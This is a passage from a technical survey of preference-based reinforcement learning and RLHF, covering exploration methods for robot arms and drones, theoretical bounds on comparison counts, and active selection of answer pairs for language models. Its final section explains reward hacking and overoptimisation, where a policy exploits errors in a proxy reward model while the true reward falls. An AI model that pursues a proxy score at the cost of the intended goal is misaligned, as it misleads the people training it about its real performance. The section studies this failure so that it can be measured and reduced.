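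On the six tasks in the table above, SENIOR averaged 97 per cent when built on MRN and 86 per cent when built on PEBBLE. On Door Lock it came close to 100 per cent with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. The bonus and the question rule each improved on MRN when used alone. Every pair is equally easy for the scripted teacher, so the test leaves out the main reason for choosing easy pairs. Choosing them might help a tired or inexperienced person more.

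Ni and colleagues then moved the policies to a real UR5 robot arm. For each method, they took the best policy from all its runs and tried it 20 times on each of four tasks.

| Method | Opening a door | Closing a door | Opening a box | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| PEBBLE with RUNE's bonus | 40 | 65 | 40 | 30 |
| MRN | 55 | 80 | 35 | 30 |
| MRN with RUNE's bonus | 40 | 100 | 55 | 35 |
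| QPA | 30 | 95 | 35 | 35 |
| SENIOR on MRN | 85 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

All six policies opened the simulated door in at least 95 per cent of attempts, so their simulated scores were almost no help in predicting which would open the real door. On the real door, SENIOR succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and RUNE in 8, a difference too large to attribute to chance in the attempts. But each figure describes a single policy, and another training run of the same method could have produced a better or worse one.

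### Planning with three kinds of uncertainty

RUNE's bonus works slowly, because the arm has to reach an uncertain state, store the step and train on it before its policy changes. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let the arm look ahead instead. Their method learns a model of the environment's dynamics alongside the reward model and the Q-function, with an ensemble for each. Before every action, it imagines many short sequences of actions and scores them by

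score = Σ γᵗ [ r̄ + λ_r u_r + λ_d u_d ] + γᴴ [ q̄ + λ_q u_q ]

The sum runs over the H steps of the plan, r̄ is the mean predicted reward, and q̄ is the mean estimate of the return after the plan ends. The three u terms measure uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value, and each λ weights one of them.

Suppose the models agree about a familiar seven-step plan with a total predicted reward of 3.0. An unfamiliar plan of the same length has a predicted reward of 2.5, but its uncertainty at each step is 0.1 for reward and 0.2 for dynamics. With both weights at 0.5, and leaving out discounting and the final value, the unfamiliar plan gains a bonus of 7 × 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.05. Its total of 3.55 is higher than the familiar plan's 3.0, so it is chosen.

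The planner starts with 512 action sequences, keeps the best 64, samples new ones around them and repeats this for six rounds. The arm carries out only the first action before the planner runs again. With a seven-step horizon, choosing one action takes about 21,500 imagined steps. The weights adjust automatically, with λ rising when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than those of a slowly updated copy and falling when they are more uncertain. Once the budget of answers runs out, the planner stops and a learned policy chooses the actions without any bonus.

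UBP2 also selects its questions optimistically. For each pair of segments, every reward model estimates the probability p that the teacher will prefer the first, and UBP2 chooses the pairs with the highest mean(p) + std(p). This rule is odd because it can favor pairs whose answers would provide almost no new information. If all the models give 0.99, the pair scores 0.99, while a pair with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scores only 0.83. Swapping the two segments can also change the score. Yet the rule did better than choosing by disagreement or entropy on the harder tasks that Nabail and colleagues tried. It also ranks pairs from the whole memory, a practice that Hu and colleagues found wasted questions.

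Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher and 5 to 15 seeds per task. They report an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, and average it over a million steps of training, so the scores reflect both learning speed and final success. UBP2 averaged 76.1, compared with 62.6 for a version without optimism, 61.6 for MRN and 60.8 for RUNE. UBP2's lead over RUNE was widest on Drawer Open (77.7 to 35.9) and also large on Door Unlock and Door Open. RUNE scored higher only on the task of pressing a coffee machine's button.

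Most of UBP2's improvement over RUNE came from how it uses uncertainty. The version without optimism, which still learns a dynamics model, scored only 1.8 points more than RUNE. On Sweep Into, that version scored 1.1, compared with 35.5 for RUNE and 36.4 for UBP2.

The advantage did not fully carry over to camera images. Both model-based versions beat the model-free methods on a simulated walker, but the model-free methods did better on the half-cheetah. Results also depend on the planning horizon, which Nabail and colleagues chose separately for each task. Lengthening it from 7 to 11 steps cut the score on Sweep Into from 36.4 to 15.0.

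### What reward uncertainty adds to the plan

UBP2 has a separate term for each kind of uncertainty, so it can be used to test RUNE's central idea. Nabail and colleagues switched off different combinations of these terms and ran each variant with five seeds. Every variant in the table below still chooses questions optimistically.

| Uncertainty term added | Other terms in the plan | Average without it | Average with it | Change |
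|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | dynamics and value | 75.5 | 76.1 | +0.6 |
| Reward | dynamics | 70.8 | 74.3 | +3.5 |
| Reward | value | 72.5 | 69.8 | −2.7 |
| Dynamics | reward and value | 69.8 | 76.1 | +6.3 |
| Dynamics | reward | 67.7 | 74.3 | +6.6 |
| Dynamics | value | 72.5 | 75.5 | +3.0 |
| Value | reward and dynamics | 74.3 | 76.1 | +1.8 |
| Value | reward | 67.7 | 69.8 | +2.1 |
| Value | dynamics | 70.8 | 75.5 | +4.7 |

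The dynamics term helped every time. The reward term, UBP2's closest equivalent to RUNE's bonus, helped twice and hurt once, for an average gain of about half a point. In the full method, it raised the score on Drawer Open by 9.4 points and lowered the score on Door Open by 13.8. Judging by the variation across tasks, the gain of 0.6 has a standard error of about 2, so the real effect could be a few points in either direction. Choosing questions optimistically helped more, since the average fell to 69.3 without it.

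UBP2's results weaken the claim that disagreement about reward is the best guide to exploration. Liang and colleagues found that RUNE's bonus beat one based on disagreement about the next state, but they gave the two bonuses the same weight despite their different units. UBP2 tunes each weight separately, and its dynamics term performs better than its reward term.

RUNE's bonus may still be useful, because UBP2 uses reward uncertainty even when its reward term is switched off. Its choice of questions still depends on how far the reward models disagree. The value term can also reflect this disagreement, because UBP2 trains its value estimates on the predictions of individual reward models. The dynamics term may partly substitute for the reward term too, since places where the next state is hard to predict are often places the arm has never shown the teacher. RUNE has no dynamics model, so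 it lacks this substitute. Isolating RUNE's idea would require comparing a planner with only the reward term to one with no uncertainty term, using the same rule for choosing questions in both. The published ablation does not include this comparison.

Nabail and colleagues also prove that UBP2's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but their proof assumes well-calibrated models, which neural ensembles may not be. A small experiment gives some reason to doubt the ensembles' calibration. When Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the uncertainty terms after training, so that the arm avoided uncertain plans, the score fell from 86 to 51 on the coffee button task and from 78 to 31 on Drawer Open. They suspect that the ensembles' disagreement is useful for guiding exploration but is a poor measure of risk.

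### Uncertainty inside the loss

RUNE fits its reward models in the usual way and uses their disagreement only afterwards. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, put the disagreement into the fitting itself. Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), treats the reward at each step as a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. Adding up the steps gives each clip a mean μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is

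P = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two ten-step clips with mean totals of 2 and 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at every step, P is 0.99. If it is 0.3, P falls to 0.77, so the model commits itself less where its members disagree.

This loss may also reduce the constant offsets between models that weaken RUNE's bonus. Under REC, such an offset increases σ and makes correct predictions less confident, which raises the loss. Minimizing the loss could also shrink the spread to zero, so Merk and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the average standard deviation towards 0.05. The spread therefore need not approach zero as answers accumulate, which makes it a less direct measure of the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

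REC's exploration bonus is the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the ensemble's standard deviation. It averages 0.8 standard deviations, sixteen times RUNE's starting weight, and its formula includes no decay. Before each round of fitting, REC also tests every ensemble member on the newest answers and resets the worst one to random weights.

Merk and colleagues added these parts one at a time to PrefPPO, the updated version of the 2017 method. Each entry below is the best score during training, averaged over three seeds, with a script supplying 1,000 answers.

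| Method | Two-legged walker | Drone flying continuous loops |
|---|---|---|
| PrefPPO | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With the new loss | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the new loss and bonus | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With resets as well (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |
| Trained on the hand-written reward | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |

On the drone, REC reached 88.4 per cent of the score obtained with the hand-written reward and PrefPPO reached 55.2 per cent, but with only three seeds the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. The bonus raised the walker's score but cut the drone's by nearly half. Adding the resets more than made up the drone's loss. Perhaps one badly fitted ensemble member was creating disagreement in places not worth visiting. Merk and colleagues did not try the resets without the bonus, so the drone results don't show that the bonus helps there.

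### When a person judges

Merk and colleagues also had a person compare the drone's flights. Collecting 1,000 usable answers took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training between questions. Leaving out ties, the person agreed with the hand-written reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent, where chance agreement would be about 50 per cent. This person had written the reward, so ignorance of the task cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are hard to express as a reward for single steps.

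Some of the gap may have other causes. The program chose many of the pairs because its reward models gave conflicting predictions for them, and such pairs are probably harder to judge than average. The person never saw the same pair twice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from inconsistent answers. Still, the figure is close to that of Cheng and colleagues, whose five students disagreed with an expert-written reward on nearly 40 per cent of backflip comparisons. A script that follows a hand-written reward is a poor substitute for a human teacher on tasks that people judge by eye.

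In a test by Hu and colleagues, such a script ranked a clip of the half-cheetah robot lying down and sliding forwards above one of it standing still, because the benchmark's reward counts only forward speed. Agents trained on the script's answers sometimes rolled over. When trained on 100 answers from two of the researchers instead, the robot ran more naturally, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE.

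The drone policies also worked outside simulation. Merk and colleagues tried four on a real 220-gram quadrotor, and all of them flew continuous loops: one trained on the hand-written reward, one with PrefPPO, and two with REC, one using scripted answers and the other human answers. Since PrefPPO's policy succeeded too, the flights support learning from comparisons in general, not REC in particular. With the same settings, REC also learned a vertical figure of eight from human answers alone, and the real drone flew it.

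### Which method to choose

For a robot arm that reports its state as a short list of numbers, UBP2 is the best choice when experience is hard to collect. It outperforms the same method without optimism, which shows that its use of uncertainty improves performance, and it has been tested on more tasks and seeds than the alternatives. The drawback is that a planner must run before every action until the answers are used up.

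When simulation is fast and collecting answers is the bottleneck, engineers can begin with PEBBLE or MRN and draw questions from recent episodes. RUNE's bonus is easy to add to either, but it is worth keeping only if it helps in otherwise identical runs. SENIOR reports the largest gains from small feedback budgets and is worth trying when success depends mainly on where the gripper goes. SENIOR's and UBP2's tests don't compare the two methods, and their scores are not comparable because SENIOR's measure performance at the end of training, while UBP2's cover the whole of training.

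Model-free methods remain a necessary comparison when the observations are camera images. Another way to use dynamics without a planner is to build them into the reward model, as *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) does. REC has the most relevant demonstration for a manoeuvre that only a person can judge, and the drone results suggest that anyone who uses its bonus should also use the resets.

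| Method | Uncertainty used | Cost | Evidence | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNE | Disagreement about reward, as a bonus | Almost none beyond PEBBLE | Mixed gains over PEBBLE; helped MRN on six of six tasks, perhaps through tuning | A cheap addition, tested with and without |
| MRN | None in its bi-level update; disagreement selects questions | Extra updates through the Q-function | Ten runs on nine tasks; lead shrinks as answers increase | Very few answers |
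| QPA | None | Lower than PEBBLE, with one reward model | Large gains in walking and running, unclear on arms | Walking robots; large reward models |
| SENIOR | Unfamiliarity of preferred positions | Density estimates | 97 per cent on six simulated tasks; best on four real ones | Arm tasks that depend on reaching the right place |
| UBP2 | Disagreement about reward, dynamics and value | Three ensembles and about 21,500 imagined steps or more per action | Ten tasks, 5 to 15 seeds; weaker from images | Expensive experience and a compact state |
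| REC | Disagreement about reward, in the loss and as a bonus | Three to five reward models, with resets | Two tasks, three seeds; real drone flights | Manoeuvres that a person judges by eye |

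## Deciding when to ask for comparisons

RUNE and its successors ask the teacher for comparisons in sessions spread across training, so a person has to stay available while the robot arm practises. The arm could instead finish exploring before asking any questions. Theorists have worked out how many comparisons each schedule needs, at least for idealised teachers and rewards. Researchers who train language models have measured how much less feedback an agent needs when it chooses its questions as it learns.

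### Exploring first and asking once

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent can gather all the behaviour it needs before a human teacher answers any questions. In the paper's method, REGIME, the agent first explores without a reward to learn a model of how its environment responds. It uses the model to choose pairs of policies, then runs each policy and records a trajectory (the states and actions of a whole episode). The teacher then compares the two trajectories in each pair, and the agent fits a reward to the answers and plans the best policy for that reward.

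The proof needs two assumptions. The teacher must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward must be linear:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Here φ is a list of d features that the designer supplies, and θ holds their unknown weights. For the door, the features might be the angle it has turned and the force on the handle. The teacher's answer then depends only on x, the difference between the two trajectories' total features.

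To avoid asking the same thing twice, the program keeps a matrix of the differences it has already covered,

Σ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …

and picks the pair of policies whose expected difference x has the largest √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x). Suppose λ is 1, and nine pairs so far have differed by one unit of angle and not at all in force. Another pair like these would score √(1/10), or 0.32. A pair that differs by one unit of force would score 1, so the program picks that one.

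This score doesn't depend on the teacher's answers, so the program can choose every pair in advance. One person can answer all the questions in one sitting, or many people can answer in parallel, and nobody has to wait while engineers refit the reward. Engineers can also reuse the same trajectories for any other reward that is linear in the same features.

Finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons. The factor κ reflects how little a teacher's choices reveal when one trajectory is much better than the other. A Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the better trajectory 99.3 per cent of the time if the total rewards differ by 5, and 99.8 per cent of the time if they differ by 6, so it takes many answers to tell a difference of 5 from a difference of 6. When a trajectory's reward can be at most 1, κ is about 5, and when it can be as much as 5, κ is about 150, which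 multiplies the bound by almost 900. The full bound also contains the fifth power of the episode length, so it shows how the number of comparisons grows but is useless for deciding how many to collect.

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with the method in *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), which asks for a comparison after every pair of episodes. With S states, A actions and d features, both methods need on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories. The teacher compares all of these pairs in the earlier method, but only on the order of κ²d²/ε² in REGIME. With 100 states, four actions, five features and κ = 5.1, REGIME needs about 310 times fewer comparisons. The saving depends on having good features. If every state-action pair needs its own weight, d is 400 and the saving falls to about five times.

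Asking about single actions can reduce κ. In a variant of REGIME, the teacher compares two actions in the same state, judging how well the episode could still turn out after each. κ then depends on how much reward one action can lose rather than on the reward of a whole episode. If an episode's reward can be as high as 10 but no single action loses more than 1, κ falls from about 22,000 to 5.1. But the teacher has to know what the best continuation would be, which is harder than comparing two finished clips.

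This advice seems to conflict with the experiments of Hu and colleagues, in which questions about old or varied behaviour helped less than questions about the agent's current behaviour. The linear assumption explains much of the difference. If reward is a weighted sum of known features, a comparison of two clumsy attempts reveals weights that apply equally to skilful ones. What a neural network learns from clumsy attempts may not apply to skilful ones, so it may need comparisons of skilful attempts, which do not exist until the agent has improved.

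### Asking while the agent learns

An agent that asks throughout can use early answers to improve its later behaviour. Theorists usually judge it by its regret. Pacchiano and colleagues have the agent run two policies per round, π₁ and π₂, and define the regret after T rounds as

regret = Σ ½ [2V(π*) − V(π₁) − V(π₂)]

where V is a policy's expected true reward and π* is the best policy. Both policies count, so the agent cannot hide a bad experiment by pairing it with a good one. Pacchiano and colleagues' bound grows with √T, which means that the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Their reward can depend on the whole trajectory, such as how smoothly the door opened, and need not be a sum over steps.

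An agent can keep regret low by being optimistic. It keeps every reward that is reasonably consistent with the teacher's answers so far, and acts on the one under which it could get the highest return. If it gets that return, it has done well. If not, the teacher's next answer helps to rule out that reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give such a method, P-OMLE, which is optimistic about the environment's dynamics as well as the reward and compares each new trajectory with the same fixed one.

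The difficulty is computation, because an optimistic agent has to search all the policies together with all the surviving rewards. With 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, note that earlier methods with regret bounds were intractable even for small, countable worlds. They raise a similar objection to REGIME, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the two policies whose features differ most.

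### One round of posterior sampling

Posterior sampling replaces that search with a random draw. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses it for ordinary rewards. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to comparisons. The agent makes two independent draws, runs the best policy for each and asks the teacher which trajectory is better.

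Suppose the teacher wants the door opened either gently or briskly, and the agent considers two candidate rewards. The first assigns 2 to a gentle opening and 1 to a brisk one, and the second reverses these values. The agent gives the first a probability of 0.6.

- With probability 0.36, both draws are gentle, and with probability 0.16, both are brisk. The agent then runs the same policy twice, so a comparison would reveal nothing about the reward.
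- With probability 0.48, the draws differ, and the agent runs one policy of each kind.

Say the draws differ and the teacher prefers the brisk opening. A Bradley–Terry teacher does this with probability 0.27 if the gentle reward is true and 0.73 if the brisk one is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the gentle reward is

(0.6 × 0.27) / (0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.73) = 0.36

In the next round, the agent therefore opens the door briskly about two times in three. If the brisk reward is correct, the expected regret falls from 0.60 to 0.36 per round. An agent that always acted on the more likely reward would have opened the door gently both times, with a regret of 1, and would have had nothing informative to show the teacher.

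Novoseller and colleagues proved that the average regret eventually approaches zero, but their guarantee gives little information about the regret after any particular number of rounds. Wu and Sun proved bounds for finite numbers of rounds and added a rule for when to ask. The program draws two rewards from its beliefs, uses each to calculate the difference in value between the two trajectories, and measures the gap between the results. It asks only if the expected gap exceeds a threshold. For a gentle and a brisk opening, the gap is 2 whenever the draws differ. They differ with probability 0.48 at the start, so the expected gap is 0.48 × 2 = 0.96. Once the program is 95 per cent sure of either reward, the expected gap is 0.19, and with a threshold of 0.2 it would stop asking.

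The threshold determines how the agent trades regret against questions. For any β between 0 and ½, Wu and Sun's methods can achieve regret of order T^(1−β) with T^(2β) comparisons. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on this trade-off as T grows. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and every other factor, it gives:

| β | Order of regret | Order of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
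| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| ½ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Wu and Sun's other method fits a single linear reward instead of maintaining full beliefs. It adds Gaussian noise to that reward and to the estimates of future return, then acts on the result. The noise is largest in directions that the comparisons have not covered, so the agent explores them. For linear dynamics and a Bradley–Terry teacher, it is the first method that both has a regret bound and runs in polynomial time. However, the factors omitted from the regret bound are large. With 10 features and 10 steps, one term exceeds 10¹⁴ however few rounds the agent plays.

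Both methods compare a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the previous round. Christiano and colleagues had compared trajectories from the same policy, but Wu and Sun warn that such trajectories become too similar as the policy becomes less random.

### Using an ordinary algorithm

Wang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an existing algorithm designed for numerical rewards can learn from comparisons through an interface, so no special algorithm is needed. The interface keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the teacher's answers. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give roughly the same value for how much better it is than one fixed reference trajectory. If they do, the interface returns that value without asking the teacher. Otherwise, it asks the teacher for the same comparison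 many times and converts the share of answers favouring the new trajectory into a reward. For example, if 73 of 100 answers favour the new trajectory, its reward is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, above the reference.

The algorithm then needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how accurate the labels must be, and not directly on how many episodes the algorithm runs. The result has three main conditions:

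- The true reward belongs to a class of functions that the designer has specified.
- The designer knows the link function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of choice, and its slope never gets too close to zero.
- The algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward. For worlds with countable states, an error of about ε/H is acceptable, where H is the number of steps.

Because of the condition on the slope, a teacher who never errs can be a problem. Suppose a robot can leave the door half open every time, or use a risky movement that opens it fully half the time and slams it shut the other half. A consistent teacher ranks fully open above half open above slammed. Rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0.6 and 0. The risky movement averages 0.5, so it is better under the first set of rewards and worse under the second, and no number of this teacher's comparisons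 between outcomes can settle which set is right. Only occasional mistakes could settle it, and only if the designer knows how the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in reward. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even with only two candidates for it.

Wang and colleagues describe the reduction as having "small or no extra cost", but it can require many answers from people. With 10 states, four actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, their bounds give about one million episodes, as with a known reward. They also give at least 64 million comparisons, even with the steepest slope a Bradley–Terry curve can have. P-OMLE, which builds the comparisons into the learning algorithm, needs fewer when the reward has many parameters. The interface also needs independent answers to the same question, and a person asked 100 times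 will probably repeat the first answer. A designer would therefore need 100 different people and would learn an average of their preferences.

### Which two answers to show

Training a language model on comparisons is a simpler version of the problem. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the teacher compares two answers to the same prompt. There are no dynamics to learn, but the number of possible answers is enormous. The usual practice, called passive exploration, is to sample two answers from the model and show them to the teacher.

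Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested more selective rules. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate answers, and a rule picked two to compare. The rules that used uncertainty relied on an ensemble of ten small reward models. A much larger model, trained on human choices, served as a simulated teacher. After each batch of 32 comparisons, the researchers updated the reward models but not the language model. To measure progress, they had the language model write 100 answers to each new prompt, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, and estimated how often the simulated teacher preferred it to an ordinary answer.

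One rule, infomax, is the same disagreement sampling that RUNE uses to pick its questions. Another, double Thompson sampling, is posterior sampling again: it draws two reward models at random and shows the favourite answer of each. Suppose two reward models give four answers these scores:

| Answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| C | −1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

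One model gives C a 0.88 probability of beating D, and the other gives it 0.12. For A against B, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. Infomax selects C and D for comparison because the models' predictions differ more for that pair, even though both models rank C and D as the worst answers. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B.

Because of this difference, infomax did very well at first in the experiment but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the 30,000 comparisons that passive exploration took to reach the same level. The best rule without uncertainty estimates, which favoured answers with high predicted reward, also did clearly worse than double Thompson sampling. These results are averages over five seeds.

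### Optimism without a bonus network

Several methods from 2024 apply optimism to the language model itself. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, with weight β on the KL penalty, then the best policy π satisfies

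r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + V

for every answer y to a prompt. V is the best achievable value, counting the penalty, and is the same for all answers. It therefore cancels when a teacher compares two of them, so the policy's own probabilities can serve as a reward model.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) turns this equation into an exploration method, XPO, by adding one term to the training loss. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the reference model writes another. Besides fitting the teacher's choices, XPO lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. This is optimistic because, for a fixed reward, lowering an answer's probability raises V in the equation. With β = 0.1, halving the probability raises V by 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. This amounts to assuming that there are better answers among those the model has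 seldom tried, and it shifts probability towards them.

Xie and colleagues also prove that passive exploration can fail, using an example with only two possible answers in which the reference model almost never gives the better one. DPO can then remain well short of the best policy for as many as ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. XPO's bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β, but it does grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and it assumes that training finds the best solution to a non-convex problem.

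*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) instead starts with the reward model, adding optimism to its fitting and then rewriting the reward in terms of the policy. The method, SELM, improved two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on standard tests of chat quality. Cen and colleagues published a similar idea, value-incentivised preference optimisation, in the same month. Xie and colleagues say its guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL weight, a dependence that XPO avoids. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) later changed how the program samples answers and proved a regret bound polynomial in all of the model's parameters.

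There is only limited evidence that these optimistic terms reduce the amount of feedback needed in practice. Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less data, but they call the evaluation preliminary.

### Savings at larger scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by the Google DeepMind group behind the 2024 study. This time the language model learned too. The group trained Gemma, a nine-billion-parameter model, on up to 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices.

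Gemma wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The program then showed the simulated teacher the pair for which predictions of the teacher's choice varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. When the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." After every 64 choices, the program updated the reward model and the language model.

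Updating so often had caused earlier systems to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each answer. If the reward model gives one of two answers a 0.7 probability of being chosen, the signals would normally be +0.2 and −0.2. With a constant of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full method matched the performance of an offline method that used 200,000. The offline method collected all its choices from the original model before fitting a reward, much as REGIME does, but without carefully selecting pairs. If a person took a minute to compare two answers, 180,000 fewer comparisons would save 3,000 hours.

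Only part of this tenfold reduction comes from using uncertainty. A version that updated just as often but chose its pairs at random also did much better than the offline method, though not as well as the ensemble. For language models, then, there is good evidence for asking for comparisons throughout training, and additional evidence for using uncertainty to choose which pairs to compare.

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices would eventually be as useful as one billion, a thousandfold reduction. They get that figure by extending the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested. A small error in the fitted curve would greatly change the projection, so the tenfold result is more reliable.

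Asghari and colleagues use a selection rule that is essentially infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. A likely reason for its success is that the language model now improves during training, so fewer of the 16 candidates are poor answers that waste a question. They report no direct comparison of the two rules in the new setting.

The same simulated teacher supplied the choices and judged the final answers, so the test could not reveal apparent improvements that a real person would dislike. It also treated every pair as equally easy to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for their informativeness can produce ones that people find hard to answer, and that people may not want to wait while a program searches for the best question.

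### What the bounds leave out

Almost all of these guarantees assume that the teacher's choices come from a fixed reward plus a known kind of noise. But people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward can reproduce. For such teachers, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly random, that is preferred to any other at least half the time. If each of three ways of opening the door always beats one of the others and loses to the other, the winner uses each a third of the time. The agent can find this policy by training two copies of itself against each other. This method handles circular preferences, but not preferences that change during the questioning.

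The guarantees also fail if the true reward lies outside the assumed class, for example because it depends on how loud an action is and the designer's features do not record sound. Once the answers have ruled out most candidate rewards, those that remain can all score a loud slam and a quiet push of similar angle and force in the same way. Wang and colleagues' interface would then label both without asking for a comparison.

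Finally, regret measures the reward lost to bad actions but does not forbid them. The proofs assume bounded rewards, so breaking the door counts as no worse than the lowest possible score for one episode, even if the arm can never use that door again. In the posterior sampling example, an agent that gives the brisk reward a probability of 5 per cent still opens the door briskly in one episode out of 20. REGIME can be more dangerous because it looks for policies with very different features, and one of those features is force on the handle. This does no damage in a simulator, but with a real door, engineers would have to exclude the dangerous policies before the program chooses its pairs.

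## How a mistaken reward does damage

A reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons is bound to be wrong about some behaviour. These errors do more harm than added noise in training would, because the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward and so tends to end up where the prediction is too high. Researchers call the reward the agent trains on the proxy. They call it reward hacking or overoptimisation when the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls.

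### Choosing the highest score

Suppose ten ways of turning the handle are equally good, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each score is 0 on average, but the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 on average. If an arm picks the top-scoring action, its predicted reward is therefore 1.54 on average, while its true reward is 0. With 1,000 actions, the top score averages 3.24.

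If the actions also differ in true value, part of the search finds real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score x̂ that is the sum of a true reward X and an independent error Z, both normal with mean zero:

E[X | x̂] = x̂ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the true reward and the error in the score have equal variances, an action that scores 3 has a true reward of 1.5 on average. This shortfall is harmless, since a higher score still means a higher expected reward.

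Harm requires a different pattern of errors, such as large errors on rare actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 breaks the handle but gets the highest score of all. A better search then makes the result worse, because the arm is more likely to find and therefore choose such an action. The chance of finding one is 1 per cent if the arm considers ten random actions and 63 per cent if it considers 1,000. With 10,000, it is almost certain to find one.

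Checking the model's calibration on new clips reveals both patterns. If the model gives clips of the latest policy a 0.9 probability of beating earlier ones but the teacher prefers them only half the time, the arm has been learning behaviour that the model overrates. The damage can be noticeable even in a simple selection task. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to pick the top-scoring summary of a text. That summary beat a human-written one 32.0 per cent of the time, and 39.2 per cent after they retrained the model to give lower scores to the summaries it had scored highest.

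### The rise and fall of the true reward

To trace how the true reward changes, one needs far more judgements than people can supply. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. Its choices between 90,000 pairs of answers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. One method of optimisation, best-of-n, writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

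best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The first curve is a parabola. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the whole gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

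Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n before its gold score peaked, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

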